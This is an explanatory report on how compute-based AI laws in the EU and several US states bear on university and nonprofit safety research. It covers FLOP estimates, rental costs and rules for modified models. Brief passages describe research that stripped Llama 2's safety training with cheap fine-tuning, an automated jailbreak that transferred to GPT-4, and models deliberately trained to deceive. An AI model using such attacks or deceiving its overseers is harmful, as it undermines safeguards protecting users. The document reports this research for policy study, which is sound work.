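# How AI regulatory thresholds affect academic and nonprofit safety research

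## Safety research outside AI companies and the rules that can reach it

AI safety research is work to find, measure or reduce the harms AI models can cause. It includes evaluation (measuring what a model can do and how it behaves), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and alignment (getting a model to act as its makers and users intend). The companies that build the largest models do much of this work. University laboratories and nonprofit institutes also do it, and since they do not sell the models they study, they can check the companies' claims independently.

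Since 2024 the European Union and several US states have passed laws on advanced AI models. Legislators aimed these laws mainly at large companies, which they identified by a numerical threshold, such as the computation used to build a model or the developer's annual revenue, or by an act, such as releasing a model. Some laws exempt research. These criteria only roughly separate companies from universities, and US export rules, which predate the AI laws, apply to both. A safety researcher may therefore be subject to a law directly or be affected through the company whose model she studies.

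### Models, weights and training

A model is a mathematical function, run on a computer, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on its weights, and a large model has billions of them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* of 2026 defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs.

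Training starts with weights that produce nonsense. The developer runs the model on a batch of text or images, measures how far its output is from the desired one, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train a model, and the laws set their thresholds at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOPs. Developers train models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many operations at once. Nvidia's widely used A100 can perform about 310 trillion operations a second.

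Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually with far less compute than the original training. A researcher might fine-tune a general model on medical questions, or on examples of deceptive answers to see whether the deception spreads to other subjects.

What a researcher can do with a model depends on her access to it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, then run, inspect and alter it on their own machines. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders can use it only through a chat website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send inputs and collect outputs. The developer can limit that access, change the model or close the account. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 95 notable models for 2025. API access was the most common form of release, covering 45 of them, followed by unrestricted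 open weights. Eighty of the 95 came without their training code.

### What outside groups do with models

Some groups train their own models, mostly small ones, because a researcher who chose the training data can trace a behaviour back to its cause. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained the Pythia family of language models so that others could study how a model changes during training. Training the version with one billion weights took three days on 64 GPUs. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) estimated that, with more efficient methods, a university group could repeat that run in 18 days on four A100s. They extrapolated from the time taken by a few training steps and did not complete the run.

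Modifying an open-weight model costs much less. Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish spent a few hundred dollars modifying Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 and cut the rate at which it refused harmful instructions to below 1%. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit that lends computing time to outside researchers, lists their work among the projects on its *Compute Cluster* web page. The result matters for policy because it means that safety training in a downloadable model offers little protection against someone willing to spend a little money. Outsiders can establish this only if they have the model's weights or the developer's permission to fine-tune it.

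Researchers can test a closed model without its weights if they have an account and the developer tolerates the testing. Bo Li of the University of Illinois and a large group of colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT models for toxic language, stereotypes, leaks of private information, unfairness and several other faults. Their paper won an outstanding-paper award in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Such tests consist largely of prompts written to provoke bad output, which can look much like misuse to the company.

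Safety researchers also publish their methods and models. Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to develop an automated attack that also got past the safety guardrails of closed models, including GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They published the paper and the code, so other researchers could repeat the attack and test defences against it, but people with worse motives could use it too. Publishing a model's weights goes further, because nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, releases its Olmo models with weights, training code and data. Stanford HAI reports that a 2025 Olmo model came close on several benchmarks to Grok 4, a company model with nearly 90 times as many weights.

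### Kinds of rule and kinds of effect

Four kinds of rule can affect these activities. A threshold triggers legal duties when a number passes a set level or a certain act takes place. A licence is permission that a developer must obtain before training or releasing a model. An export control requires permission before chips, software or technical knowledge go abroad. In the United States, it also covers "deemed exports", where someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish information or report it to an authority.

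Legislators usually combine different kinds of rules. In California, New York and Illinois, a compute threshold determines which developers are covered, a revenue threshold determines which of those count as large, and both groups mostly have to disclose information. New York and Illinois also come close to requiring a licence, because a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement on file.

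A rule can affect a research group in three ways. It may bind the group directly, so that the group must file the report or apply for the permission itself. It may bind somebody else but change which models the group can reach. For example, a company might keep a model's weights private because releasing them would bring new obligations, which denies access to every laboratory that would have downloaded them. This second effect can also help researchers. The Illinois General Assembly excluded access given mainly for research or evaluation from its definition of "deploy", so a company can give outside testers an unreleased model without first publishing the transparency report that deployment requires. Finally, a rule may limit what the group can publish, for instance by attaching duties to the release of weights or by restricting which source code may go to foreign colleagues.

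Exempting universities from a statute frees their researchers from its requirements but does not change how it affects their access to models. Exempt researchers still work with whatever models companies choose to offer under the statute.

### The laws in play

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model is one that can do many different tasks and that others can build into many products. A GPAI model "with systemic risk" is one with the most advanced capabilities. Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The US state laws define a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained a foundation model (a broadly trained model adaptable to many tasks) with more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue.

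| Law | Trigger | Date of effect | Research exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as amended in 2026 | Placing a GPAI model on the EU market; further duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | GPAI rules since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026; high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Yes: for models and systems made solely for scientific research, and for research before market release |
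| California SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | 1 January 2026 | None for universities |
| New York RAISE Act | Same two thresholds | 1 January 2027 | Accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same two thresholds | 1 January 2027; safety framework and annual audit from 1 January 2028 | None for universities |
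| US Export Administration Regulations | Exporting controlled chips, software or technology, or releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the US | Long in force; controls on advanced AI chips since October 2022 | Yes: for technology and software from research intended for open publication; chips stay controlled |

The 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed the rules for high-risk systems (AI in sensitive uses or inside regulated products). The chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models had applied for more than a year by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated that month.

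Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois threshold definitions as materially identical to those in California and New York. The three state laws differ in how they treat universities. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York has an explicit academic exemption and California does not. The exemption also covers Empire AI, a computing consortium in New York, but nonprofits such as CAIS and Ai2 are neither colleges nor universities.

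### How much computing power outside groups have

Whether a compute threshold can apply to a university group depends on the group's hardware, and most groups have very little. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Between 70% and 80% used their GPUs for work such as fine-tuning, running existing models or training small ones, and 57% used them to analyse models. Only 17% trained models from scratch, and those models had fewer than a billion weights. The sample was small, consisted mostly of doctoral students and was recruited through word of mouth and social media. Allen and Taufer still relied on it in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026).

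A much larger body of evidence points the same way. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 foundation model papers accepted by eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024 and found a median of four GPUs per paper. Only about one paper in six gave the number, and 46% of authors surveyed reported using more than their paper had stated, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher. The study found no strong link between computing resources and whether a paper came from a university or a company, which suggests that ordinary published research is similar in both places. The gap is in very large training runs and in the machines that serve customers.

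AI companies have far more computing power than academic and nonprofit researchers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five companies had at the end of 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the GPU generation after the A100: about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These estimates are highly uncertain, and much of the capacity is used to answer users' questions; research and development took roughly half of OpenAI's. Harvard's Kempner Institute announced in March 2026 that its cluster would grow to 1,144 GPUs of mixed types, and OpenAI's total is about 1,500 times larger. Yet very few academic institutions offer computing on the Kempner's scale, its director told John (2026) in *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute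 at Harvard*. The CAIS cluster for safety researchers has 256 A100s, and the centre limited new outside applications to holders of safety grants from one funder, Schmidt Sciences.

The gap in computing power between universities and companies has been growing. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) reports that university clusters in the United States grow by about 18% a year, compared with 78% for industrial ones. Epoch AI estimates that the private sector held 80% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, up from 40% in 2019. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) calculates that in March 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of the performance of the largest company machine. Shared public facilities help a little. A pilot for a US national AI research resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in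 two and a half years, and in September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version, as Allen and Taufer report.

According to Stanford HAI's report, industry produced 87 of the notable models of 2025 and academia produced one, so safety researchers outside AI companies depend on those companies' models. Groups without industrial computing power can study small models and efficient methods, but may be unable to reproduce or challenge a company's claims about its largest systems. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) makes this point about European universities' ability to scrutinise AI. A rule that cuts off access to a model is therefore a greater risk to most outside groups than a rule that regulates them directly.

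The thresholds are far out of reach for the typical group. Four A100s running nonstop at full rated speed would need about 250 years to perform 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, and 2,500 years to perform 10^26, the threshold in the state laws. The Kempner cluster, rated at 1.79 billion billion operations a second, would need about 65 days for 10^25 and 21 months for 10^26. Real training runs achieve well under the rated speed, so the actual times would be considerably longer, and the institute would have to devote the whole cluster to one project. National facilities can be much larger. Khandelwal and colleagues confirmed a Swiss plan for 10,000 H100s shared among the country's universities. At roughly 10^15 operations a second each, those chips could in principle pass the EU threshold in under two weeks.

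## Training compute thresholds and the research models that cross them

In 2025 ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, an open-weight language model. Its largest version took a little under two-thirds of the EU threshold of 10^25 operations to train. Few research groups could use that much compute, but Apertus shows that a university can come close to the threshold.

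Whether a training compute threshold applies to a research group depends on how much compute the group uses to train its models, where legislators set the threshold, and whether they later change it.

### Estimating a model's training compute

The usual estimate for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (another word for weights) and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. A token is a unit of text, typically a short word or part of a longer one.

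The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training requires per weight for each token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to change the weight takes about four more, two to trace the error back through the network and two to calculate how far to shift the weight. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) popularised the formula. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models accept it as one way of estimating compute.

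| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^23 | Compared with 10^25 | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | EleutherAI, nonprofit | 12 billion | 0.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10^22 | 0.2 times | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Olmo 3 32B | Ai2, nonprofit | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11 times | 11% | 1.1% |
| Evo 2 40B | Arc Institute, nonprofit, with partners | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 times | 22% | 2.2% |
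| Apertus 70B | Swiss universities and supercomputing centre | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63 times | 63% | 6.3% |

The formula can be checked against hardware records. The one-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 1.8 × 10^21 operations. Training took three days on 64 A100 GPUs, which could have performed about 5.2 × 10^21 operations at full rated speed. The two figures agree if the chips achieved 35% of that speed, which is normal for a training run. The Apertus team's figure for its 70-billion-parameter model, about 6.7 × 10^24 operations, is also close to the estimate above.

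Two of the inputs, D and N, are easy to get wrong. D counts every token the model processes, so text used four times in training counts four times. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each token, N should count only the active weights. Ai2's OLMoE has 6.9 billion weights but uses about 1.3 billion of them for each token, and it processed roughly 5 trillion tokens in training. The active weights give 4 × 10^22 operations, while the total would give 2 × 10^23 and wrongly put the model above the EU's lowest threshold.

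Anyone can do these calculations for the research models in the table, because the groups that made them publish the inputs, which companies mostly do not. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the regimes in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

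### What each threshold covers and what it costs to reach

The Commission's guidelines contain the lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds that figure and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This test is only indicative, so a model above the threshold may fall outside the category if it can do only one narrow task. The Commission chose the figure to correspond roughly to a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. By the formula, a billion-parameter model would need nearly 17 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

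Open research models now routinely pass 10^23 FLOP. Olmo 3 and Apertus both do, including their smaller versions, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Pythia-12B, from 2023, falls short. Evo 2 used 22 times that much compute, but it generates DNA sequences, so the indicative threshold does not apply to it. Passing the threshold does not by itself create duties for a research group, because those depend on whether and how the group places the model on the market.

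The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. No model in the table reaches that threshold. The Commission can amend the figure, but as Ansari points out, the Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically as training runs grow.

The state laws in California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10^26. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies. (Reinforcement learning, or RL, trains a model by rewarding good answers to problems.) A group therefore cannot stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages. The EU has a separate one-third rule for groups that modify somebody else's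 model.

South Korea also set its threshold at 10^26 operations. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the accompanying decree applies the Act's safety duties to systems whose cumulative training compute reaches that level and that also meet further criteria on technology and risk. Operators must identify, assess and reduce the risks of these systems and maintain a process for handling accidents. Apertus was trained with about a sixteenth of the threshold amount.

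The estimates below give the cost of reaching each level by renting GPUs. They assume that an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour and achieves 40% of its rated 10^15 operations a second.

| Training compute | H100 hours | Approximate cost | Where the level appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 69,000 | $170,000 | EU mark for a general-purpose model; US biological threshold, 2023–2025 |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | $17 million | EU presumption of systemic risk |
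| 10^26 | 69 million | $170 million | California, New York, Illinois and South Korea; US general threshold, 2023–2025 |

These figures cover only the final run. Staff, data and failed experiments cost extra, while newer chips and lower-precision arithmetic can make a run cheaper. As a rough comparison, California's vetoed SB 1047 set a threshold of $100 million in training costs, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the state's governor.

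A well-equipped institution could carry out a training run of 10^23 operations, at the bottom of the scale. At 35% of their rated speed, the typical academic group's four A100s would need about seven years, the Center for AI Safety's 256 A100s six weeks, and the Harvard Kempner Institute's expanded cluster less than two days. No ordinary research grant would cover a run at the state threshold of 10^26 operations. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, and such a run would cost less than 2% of that.

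### Executive Order 14110 and the biological threshold

The United States had a federal compute threshold for just under fifteen months. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing models with more than 10^26 operations of training compute. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of their red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. As Ansari describes, the cluster threshold combined a speed of 10^20 operations a second with fast networking. The Kempner cluster would have had about 2% of that speed.

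For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the order set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Officials feared that such a model could help somebody design a dangerous pathogen, but biological models are usually much smaller than the leading language models, and a single threshold of 10^26 would not have covered any of them.

This rule could have applied to nonprofit research such as Evo 2, a model that predicts the effects of mutations and generates new DNA sequences. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, developed it with Nvidia and several universities, using about 22 times the compute set by the biological threshold. The institute announced Evo 2 in February 2025, after several months of training, so at least part of the training almost certainly took place while the order was in force. It was less clear whether a nonprofit had to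 report, because the clause on models referred to "companies", which the order did not define, whereas the clause on clusters also covered individuals and other organisations.

A compute count also leaves out the choice of training data. Arc's researchers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from Evo 2's training data to make the model less useful for designing pathogens. The model would have had the same compute and come under the same rule if they had included those viruses.

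President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. Ansari attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14179, but that order came three days later and directed agencies to review actions taken under the revoked order. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finalized it. The states that later adopted the 10^26 threshold left out the lower biological threshold, so their laws do not cover Evo 2.

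### The argument that compute thresholds spare academics

One of the main reasons supporters favor compute thresholds is that they place little burden on small developers. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that governments use compute as a proxy for capability and risk. In Belfield's account, the 10^26 threshold is meant to rise over time so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems, and training runs below it avoid the regulatory burden. Ansari adds that compute is a practical choice because large training runs need buildings and electricity that are hard to hide, governments can restrict access to the chips, and operations can be counted.

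The argument that a compute threshold will exempt academic research has two premises. The first is that a model needs a great deal of training compute to become dangerous, and the second is that this much compute costs more than universities and nonprofits can spend. If both are true and legislators set the threshold at the level at which models become dangerous, it will not cover academic research.

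The cost claim alone shows that academics fall below 10^26 today. The claim about danger matters because it gives legislators a reason to leave the threshold there. If models below it turn out to be dangerous, legislators have a reason to lower or replace it, and research groups could then come under the law without changing what they do. *The Closing Window* (2026) makes a similar point about regulation in general: training thresholds work only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and the models people can train below the threshold stay harmless.

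The cost claim is true of most groups and will probably remain so. If US university clusters keep growing at 18% a year, they will take about 14 years to become ten times larger. But the largest research models were trained with resources beyond ordinary university budgets. The Swiss team used a national supercomputer, and Arc had Nvidia as a partner. When a government or company supplies the chips, the market price of computing is a poor guide to what a group can train. Distributed training, in which clusters at several sites work on one model, could also let institutions pool their hardware. *The Closing Window* treats this as a weakness of regulation, because a developer could spread a dangerous run across clusters that are each too small to attract monitoring.

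Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, compared models across many benchmarks and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 15 months, and the compute used to train Apertus would be enough in about 19 months.

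Estimates differ on how fast the compute needed for a given result falls. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three earlier estimates in which this compute halves every six to eight months, so a tenfold saving would take 20 to 27 months. It argues that their agreement is misleading, since two of them concern training and the third concerns the cost of running models, which has fallen mostly because developers train small models to imitate large ones. *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the compute later developers need to match a given capability falls by up to sixtyfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold saving would take under seven months. One objection is that this figure is partly inflated because some developers, such as xAI with Grok 3, used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods, which made the next models to reach the same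 level look unusually efficient.

Even the slowest of these rates is fast compared with legislation, so within a few years a fixed threshold would no longer correspond to the same capabilities as when legislators chose it. Academic models can become much more capable while staying below the threshold, which is good for research but weakens the case for leaving small models unregulated.

Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. A developer can often improve the answers by letting a model reason for longer, or by running it many times and choosing the best result. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing compute thresholds and found that all of them base duties on training compute and none on inference compute. It cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing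 parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using more inference compute than usual. It still describes compute thresholds as useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look.

Excluding inference from training compute totals mostly helps outside researchers, since evaluation and red-teaming consist largely of inference. A nonprofit could run an open-weight model millions of times in search of failures without adding to the model's training compute. Running the model to cause harm would not add to it either, so a future rule on inference would have to distinguish research from misuse by something other than the amount of compute.

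### What Anthropic's figures change

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

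The same day, Anthropic co-founder McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss some highly capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. McCandlish also said that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside regulation. McCandlish wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a single training run.

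The statement covers only Anthropic, which believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. The total includes the later stages of training, as the forum user backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, so Anthropic did not get under 10^26 by leaving out reinforcement learning. But a reply to that post points out that the word "most" allows for the largest models, probably including Claude Mythos and Fable, to have used more. This matters in California, where one model above 10^26 is enough to make a company a frontier developer, but the duties tied to a "frontier model" do not extend to the company's smaller models.

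The statement weakens the argument about academics more on danger than on cost. Anthropic said that many of these models used considerably less than 10^26 operations, but not how much less. Training a model with 3 × 10^25 operations would still cost about $50 million on the assumptions above, and developing the methods behind it would cost far more, so universities still cannot build frontier models. But Kaplan's figures show that some of the most capable models in the world fall below the state threshold, as Apertus and Pythia do.

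### How many models will cross each line

Many models already exceed the lowest threshold. In April 2024, Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* listed 81 models trained with more than 10^23 operations, and research groups have since trained several more.

Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives the most detailed forecast for the higher thresholds. It estimates that 103 to 306 foundation models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 FLOP (both 90% confidence intervals). The paper projects that each year will add more models than the last, because spending on training keeps growing while the thresholds stay fixed.

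Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, which covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast was that it would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A moving threshold would suit most research groups because it would rise with company spending, leaving their models further below it each year. Its drawback is that models would no longer be regulated once the largest training run used more than ten times their compute, even if their capabilities were still dangerous.

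Anthropic's figures are a reason to lean towards the lower end of these forecasts, at least for the 10^26 threshold. Forecasters rely on outside estimates of companies' compute use, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high.

### What lower thresholds would do to research groups

Two proposals would move the existing thresholds in opposite directions. Erben and colleagues, cited by Ansari, recommend raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that US regulation of large developers' models start at 10^25 instead of 10^26. McCandlish acknowledged that this might bring more Anthropic models under regulation than models from most competitors.

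David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, opposes the lower figure of 10^25, which a draft federal bill from Anthropic uses. In October 2026 he wrote that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). At the end of November he argued that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small firms and independent developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Kaplan's statement, made two days after that article, means the gap is less than tenfold for most of this year's Claude models. Sacks has a stronger case that the bill would cover more companies over time, since the number of developers above 10^25 will grow.

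The research models in the table would all stay below 10^25 operations, but Apertus would have little room to grow. A successor with 120 billion parameters and the same 15 trillion tokens would use 1.1 × 10^25 operations and exceed the threshold. A revenue test, or some other condition limiting the law to large companies, would then matter a great deal. Anthropic's recommendation includes such a condition.

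A threshold of 10^25 would probably affect more researchers through the open-weight models they download. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, between the two thresholds. If release brings new duties, a company with a model in that range may decide to keep its next one closed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took only about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train because it uses 37 billion of its weights at a time, so it would fall below both thresholds.

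Some proposals for international treaties set much lower thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify compute levels. The strictest, by Scher and colleagues, would regulate training from 10^22 operations and prohibit it above 10^24. It would also regulate any cluster the size of 16 H100s or more. Under those rules, training Pythia-12B would require a licence or monitoring, and training Olmo 3 32B, Evo 2 or Apertus 70B would be illegal. Two of the other proposals would start regulating at 10^25 and prohibit training only above 10^27, so they would not cover any of these four models.

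Some threats come from models so small that no practical threshold could separate them from models used for legitimate work. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for several kinds of attack with the compute used in common academic and business work. A single academic experiment could take as much compute as generating hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. The paper concludes that lowering thresholds enough to block such attacks would significantly disrupt legitimate research and commerce. This is strong evidence against using compute thresholds to control disinformation or fraud. It is less relevant to lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, which is still far above the compute used in ordinary academic work.

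California could change its rules soon. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and might need further legislation. The Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. It must take account of input from academics and the open-source community, and align the definitions with federal law where that is consistent with the Act's purposes. If Congress adopted a threshold of 10^25, California would therefore have a reason to follow.

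In November 2026, the governor's office published separate recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says in one place that the standards are for "all AI developers" and in another that they are for all AI companies. A university that trains models is a developer but not a company, so whether it would have to pay for independent tests would depend on the wording of any bill.

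### Capability triggers

Legislators could instead base duties on what a model can do. The EU already does this in part, since the European Commission can designate a general-purpose model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. A capability trigger would cover a dangerous model trained with relatively little compute, and it could exempt a large model that is good only at forecasting the weather.

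A capability threshold would also be harder for a research group to plan around. A group can calculate 6 × N × D before renting any GPUs, but it can only learn what a model can do by training and testing it. The California review has to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple that decision is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute thresholds do well on the first two criteria, and capability thresholds do badly. But capability is easier for outsiders to verify once a model is available, because they can test it without knowing how the company trained it.

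A trigger based on dangerous behaviour is a particular concern for safety researchers, who sometimes deliberately train models to deceive or pursue harmful goals to study how the behaviour arises and whether a proposed safeguard removes it. These models are usually small and would never approach a compute threshold, but a behaviour-based rule could cover them. The test results that brought a model under the law might also be the findings that the researchers wanted to publish.

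Which research models a threshold covers depends on what it measures. Kaplan's December article discusses one possible measure, pretraining loss, which records how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested that companies use it to set common limits on themselves. Pretraining loss is a single number that helps forecast a model's strength, but it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their skill at coding and scientific problems. A limit based on it probably wouldn't affect academic models, whose loss is much higher than that of the leading companies' models, and it would miss a small biological model. A threshold based on tests for specific dangers, such as help with making a pathogen, would catch that model. It would also require groups like the Arc Institute to run those tests,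 and few of them now have the staff or secure facilities to do so.

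## When modifying an existing model counts as developing a new one

Most outside safety work starts from an open-weight model someone else trained. A researcher might fine-tune the model, average its weights with those of another model, or train a smaller model on its answers. The original developer has usually used far more compute than the researcher will, so the researcher's legal position depends on whose compute the law counts.

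The European Commission compares the compute used to modify a model with the compute used for the original model. California and New York add the two amounts together to classify the model, but they classify the developer by the compute that developer used.

### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act's recitals, which explain its aims, allow a modified general-purpose AI (GPAI) model to count as a new model. However, the Act does not specify when the person who modified the model becomes the new model's provider. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes part of this uncertainty to the lack of a clear definition of an AI model.

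The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a test for "downstream modifiers", people who change a GPAI model and are neither its original provider nor working on that provider's behalf. The Commission considers a modifier to be the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than one third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

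If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission sets the cutoff at a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP for any other GPAI model. The costs below use the same rental price and chip speed as the estimates in the previous section.

| Original model | Modification compute that makes the modifier a provider | Approximate cost |
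|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B, compute known | More than 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | $3.6 million |
| Systemic-risk model, compute unknown | More than 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $5.8 million |
| Other GPAI model, compute unknown | More than 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | $58,000 |

Each fallback is about the lowest value that the one-third test would normally give for that class of model. A group working on Apertus would face a threshold about 60 times lower if the Swiss team had not published its figures. Researchers can therefore use more compute before reaching the threshold when they build on models whose developers publish the number of parameters and training tokens. The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%.

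Ordinary fine-tuning is far below these levels. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 70 billion × 100 million, or 4.2 × 10^19, operations. That takes about 30 hours on one H100 and costs roughly $75. If the model is Apertus, a third of its original training compute is 50,000 times as many operations. The number of parameters is the same in the original training and this kind of fine-tuning, so the rule effectively limits data. A group would have to train Apertus on more than 5 trillion further tokens, a third of the original 15 trillion, to become its provider.

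The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one. A fixed threshold would have treated the same experiment differently depending on the model's size.

An April 2025 draft would have affected many more researchers because it set the modification threshold at around 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on about 7 billion tokens, at a cost of about $5,000, would have reached that threshold. A typical academic group with four A100s could have done this in under three months. Between the draft and the final version, the Commission also raised the compute level at which it considers a model general-purpose. It explained that its earlier examples below 10^23 FLOP came from academic groups and research nonprofits, and that it did not consider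 them representative of the models the Act should cover.

### Which duties attach, and to whom

Modifiers who cross the threshold and place the resulting model on the EU market take on a GPAI provider's duties, but mostly just for what they changed. Their technical documentation only has to cover the modification, and their copyright policy and public summary of training content only have to cover the data used for it. Modifiers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Modifiers who release their work as open source can avoid some of these duties.

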